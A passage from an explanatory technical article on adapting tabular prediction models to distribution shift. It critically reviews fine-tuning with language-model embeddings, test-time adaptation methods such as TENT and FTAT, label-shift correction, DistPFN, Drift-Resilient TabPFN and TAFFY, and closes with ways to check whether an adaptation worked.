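Bounds of this kind are too loose to predict a neural network's error, but the pattern is still useful. A modeller with 2,000 new rows can rely heavily on them, but one with 32 can use them only to adjust a model that already fits the new population fairly well.

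### Fine-tuning with 32 labelled rows

Zeng and colleagues tried to make such small adjustments more effective by using a language model to represent the rows. They wrote each row as text, with one sentence per column in the form "The [feature name] is [value]". An existing language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, turned the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network predicted the outcome from the embedding. Fine-tuning changes only this small network. The language model has learned what words like "lawyer" and "college" mean from large amounts of text, so the hope is that the relation between its embeddings and the outcome differs less between places.

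They tested the idea on three census tasks, using every ordered pair of 51 states and territories. This gave 7,650 shifts, on which they compared 22 algorithms in more than 261,000 configurations. Each model trained on 20,000 rows from one state. Another 32 labelled rows from the target state served to choose the settings of every method, and fine-tuning used 32 more. The table gives the share of shifts on which the network with embeddings did best, counting only shifts where the winner led by more than one percentage point:

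| Task | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning on 32 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

These results use macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. On the 500 income shifts with the strongest concept shift, embeddings improved a neural network's score by 2.4 points compared with ordinary columns. The gain was 9.9 points on the corresponding shifts for moving house, but embeddings lowered the score on those for health insurance. Fine-tuning on the new labels then raised the health insurance score by 5.4 points, which put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. Across all 2,550 health insurance shifts, the average gain from fine-tuning was only 1.2 points, so the new labels were most useful where the relation between features and label had changed most.

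The comparison with XGBoost is slightly uneven, because the fine-tuned network used 64 labelled target rows and XGBoost used only 32. Zeng and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two ways of using 64 rows with the network. Using half of them for fine-tuning was clearly better than using all of them to choose settings on two of the tasks, and slightly better on income. They did not train boosted trees on the embeddings, because trees are slow with thousands of columns.

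Adding text about each state's economy, from Wikipedia or GPT-4, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The fine-tuning technique mattered less, as updating the whole network gave similar results to updating only a small added part (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA).

Collecting a balanced set of 32 labelled rows takes far more than 32 labels when the outcome is rare. The rows for choosing settings contained equal numbers of both classes, so at a prevalence of 2% a modeller would have to label about 800 random patients to find the 16 positive ones. Thirty-two rows are also too few to show whether the fine-tuning worked. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 8 percentage points, which is larger than any of the average gains from fine-tuning in this study. Reducing the standard error to 1.4 points would take about 1,000 separate rows.

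### Making predictions more confident

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using only unlabelled test rows. One common approach is entropy minimisation. The entropy of a predicted probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. TENT, a method from 2021 that researchers developed for images, takes a batch of test rows and adjusts the network's batch-normalisation layers so that the average entropy falls.

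Minimising entropy can work when the classes form separate clusters. A photograph usually shows either a dog or a cat, so an uncertain prediction suggests that the network has failed to classify the picture properly. Making the predictions more confident moves the boundary between the classes into the empty space between the clusters. In tabular data, an uncertain prediction is often correct. In the fever example, the right prediction for a feverish patient is 14%, which has an entropy of 0.41. The nearest certain prediction is 0%, which has an entropy of zero, so minimising entropy pushes the prediction for every patient towards "no sepsis".

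Some methods avoid this by requiring the model to give the same prediction for slightly altered copies of a row. That is also harder with tables, because a borrower with slightly more debt may be a different risk, whereas a slightly rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog. *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested CoTTA, a method of this kind, with random changes to the columns. On the HELOC credit task, accuracy fell from 54% without adaptation to 46% with the smallest changes and 43% with larger ones.

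### Correcting the outcome shares

Another approach estimates the new share of each outcome and adjusts the predictions by Bayes' rule, which is the right correction for label shift. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and colleagues (2026) distinguish two established ways of estimating the shares. One uses the classifier's known error rates, as in the method of Lipton and colleagues. The other, expectation-maximisation, alternates between adjusting every prediction to the current estimate of the shares and averaging the adjusted predictions to get the next estimate. Zhang, Batista and colleagues propose updating the estimate after each row instead and report better results on two image datasets.

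In the fever example, expectation-maximisation starts from the training share of 2%. The estimate rises to 2.8% in the first round and 3.7% in the second, then settles at 10%, which matches the result from the method of Lipton and colleagues. Both estimates are therefore wrong if a virus is causing the extra fevers. Labelling 200 random patients would expose the error, since about four would have sepsis instead of the 20 expected at 10%.

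Unlike entropy minimisation, this correction works with any model that gives calibrated probabilities, including boosted trees.

### FTAT

Zhou and colleagues combine both approaches in FTAT, a method for neural networks. An earlier method, *AdapTable* (2024), needs the training data during adaptation. FTAT needs only the trained network, the outcome shares in the training data and batches of test rows. It has three parts:

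- It estimates the current outcome shares from the rows with confident predictions, corrects the estimate for the network's likely errors, smooths it over time and adjusts all predictions to it.
- It minimises entropy only on rows whose prediction agrees with the average prediction of similar rows, and gives more weight to confident ones.
- It runs several copies of the network with different learning rates and averages their predictions, because the best learning rate varies between tasks and can't be chosen without labels.

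The printed formula for the smoothing step subtracts the new estimate from the old one, so evidence that an outcome has become more common would lower its estimated share. Anyone implementing this step should compare the formula with the code.

The table gives results for a plain neural network on six TableShift tasks. Each cell shows accuracy, then balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class. A model that always predicts the same class has a balanced accuracy of 50%. LAME adjusts the network's predictions without changing the network itself.

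| Task | No adaptation | TENT | LAME | FTAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 54.4 / 58.3 | 54.4 / 58.2 | 43.1 / 50.0 | 64.1 / 63.6 |
| Voting | 79.1 / 75.7 | 78.1 / 74.1 | 63.5 / 54.6 | 80.1 / 79.1 |
| Public health insurance | 65.8 / 70.7 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 63.4 / 69.1 | 72.4 / 65.3 |
| ASSISTments | 55.9 / 60.8 | 50.9 / 56.4 | 45.1 / 51.3 | 60.2 / 63.8 |
| Diabetes | 60.8 / 60.6 | 61.3 / 61.2 | 61.5 / 61.3 | 61.7 / 61.5 |
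| Hypertension | 58.8 / 61.7 | 41.7 / 50.1 | 58.6 / 61.6 | 62.2 / 56.4 |

The older methods sometimes failed badly. TENT's F1 score on hypertension was 0.5 out of 100 because it predicted hypertension for almost nobody, although about 58% of the test patients had it. On HELOC, LAME and ODS both had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than random guessing. ODS was designed for cases where features and outcome shares shift together.

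FTAT had the highest accuracy on every task, but its average balanced accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 64.6% without adaptation. On health insurance and hypertension, balanced accuracy fell by more than five points. The published scores imply that FTAT recognised about 91% of the patients with hypertension but only about 22% of those without it. Its F1 score on this task was 73.8, and a model that predicted hypertension for everyone would score 73.7. Much of the accuracy gain on these two tasks therefore came from predicting the more common outcome more often.

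On HELOC, by contrast, both measures improved. FTAT reached 62.7% accuracy even without the correction for outcome shares, so the other parts of the method contributed most of the gain. The unadapted network's accuracy varied a lot between runs on this task, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Zhou and colleagues compared FTAT only with other ways of adapting neural networks, so the results don't show whether it beats boosted trees.

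### Methods from 2026

FTAT needs the outcome shares in the training data, which a hospital that buys a model may not have. *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation* (He and Shi, 2026) introduces PFT3A for this case. PFT3A estimates the training and test shares from the model and the unlabelled rows. It also splits the test rows into those that resemble the training data and those that don't, discards redundant dimensions, and then makes the features of the two groups more alike. He and Shi tested it on five of FTAT's six tasks and report that it did better than FTAT and the older methods on most measures. But making features more alike can remove real differences between populations, as it did for the older patients in the normalisation example.

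*Online Test-Time Adaptation in Tabular Data with Minimal High-Certainty Samples* presents another 2026 method, which uses the model's own confident predictions as labels and trains the model on those rows. This is risky under concept shift. If fevers now come from a harmless virus, a model that still confidently predicts sepsis for feverish patients will train on those wrong predictions.

DistPFN addresses a weakness of tabular foundation models. Lee, in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, observes that TabPFN leans towards the most common class among the training rows it reads, which does the most damage when the outcome shares change. According to Paper Notes' 2026 summary of the paper, DistPFN replaces each predicted probability p̂(y) with

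p̃(y) ∝ p̂(y)² / P(y)

where P(y) is the share of outcome y in the training data. This is Bayes' correction for label shift with the row's own prediction in place of the new outcome share, so DistPFN doesn't have to estimate that share. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in the training data repaid. A prediction of 80% for a new borrower stays at 80%, but a prediction of 60% falls to 36%, and every borrower with a predicted chance below 67% now counts as a likely defaulter.

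DistPFN makes the same adjustment whether or not the shares have changed. If they are still 80% and 20%, and the original probabilities were calibrated, most borrowers given a 50% to 67% chance of repaying will repay, but DistPFN predicts that they will default. If the share who repay has risen to 95%, a prediction of 60% should be raised to 88%, but DistPFN lowers it. A second version, DistPFN-T, varies the strength of the adjustment with the difference between the predictions and the training shares. Lee tested the method on 253 datasets and found larger gains under stronger shifts. The shifts were simulated changes in outcome shares, which suit the method better than a mixture of changes would.

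### Training on simulated shifts

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) pretrains a model on millions of artificial tables to try to teach it how relations change over time. Each table comes from a random causal model, a network in which every variable is a function of its causes plus noise. A second causal model takes the date as input and changes the strength of some connections in the first, so the features, the outcome shares and P(Y|X) can all shift from one period to the next. During pretraining, TabPFN receives labelled rows from earlier periods and predicts outcomes in later ones.

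On a real table, it takes as input the training rows, the period of each row and the period to predict. Suppose a lender's approval cutoff was a score of 600 in 2022, 610 in 2023 and 620 in 2024. A model that ignores the dates learns a blurred cutoff around 610, while one that has learned to follow trends can extrapolate to 630 in 2025. But if the lender scraps its rule in 2025, the model can't predict that from the earlier periods.

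Helli and colleagues compared it with XGBoost, CatBoost, the original TabPFN and methods designed for shifts over time. Across 18 datasets, its accuracy on later periods was 0.744, against 0.688 for the strongest baseline, and its AUC was 0.832, against 0.786. Training and prediction took 10.9 seconds on average. Eight of the datasets were artificial, though, and may resemble the pretraining tables more than real data do. The study also focused on small tables, while most benchmarks of shift use large ones.

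*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, October 2026) uses simulated shifts for a different purpose. Half of TAFFY's pretraining tables are ordinary. Each of the others mixes rows from up to four environments that share one causal model. To create an environment, the researchers change the outcome shares, the features, or the distribution of features within each outcome class. They can also replace the equation of a variable other than the outcome with a fixed value or a new function of the same causes. TAFFY has to predict from the mixture without an indicator of which environment each row came from.

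TAFFY also passes its context rows through the same twelve transformer blocks several times. A gate computed from summary statistics of the table controls how much the last pass counts.

TAFFY had the best average rank on all six classification and all five regression collections that Li and colleagues tried. These are general collections of tables, so the ranks measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, not robustness to shift. In pretraining, the rows to predict come from the same environments as the labelled rows, so TAFFY may work better on a table that pools several hospitals than on data from a hospital outside the table. It doesn't model time, so it can't extrapolate a trend as Drift-Resilient TabPFN can.

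### Checking whether an adaptation worked

Each option can fail without an error message, and unlabelled rows reveal only some of the failures:

| Option | Data it needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding regions of concept shift | Labelled rows from both populations | The gaps are just as large between two random halves of the training data |
| Adding a column | The column in both datasets | Accuracy stays low among the people whose predictions the column changed |
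| Retraining or fine-tuning | Labelled test rows, and others for checking | Accuracy improves on the rows used for tuning but not on later ones |
| Entropy minimisation | Batches of unlabelled test rows and a neural network | The predicted share of one outcome drifts towards 0% or 100% |
| Correcting outcome shares | Unlabelled test rows and, for most methods, the training shares | The estimated shares differ from those in a small random sample with labels |
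| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Labelled rows from several dated periods | It does worse than ordinary TabPFN on the latest period with known outcomes |
| TAFFY | Labelled rows from conditions like those at test time | It does much worse on a hospital left out of its context than on the others |

The modeller can keep the old model running next to the adapted one and label a random sample of the rows where they disagree. If there are two possible outcomes, exactly one of the models is right about each of these rows. If the adapted model is right about at least 33 of 50, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the models disagree on 10% of all rows and the adapted one is right about 66% of those, its accuracy is higher by 10% × (66% − 34%), or 3.2 percentage points. Outcomes such as loan defaults take months to be known, so even this check describes the population as it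 was when the borrowers applied.
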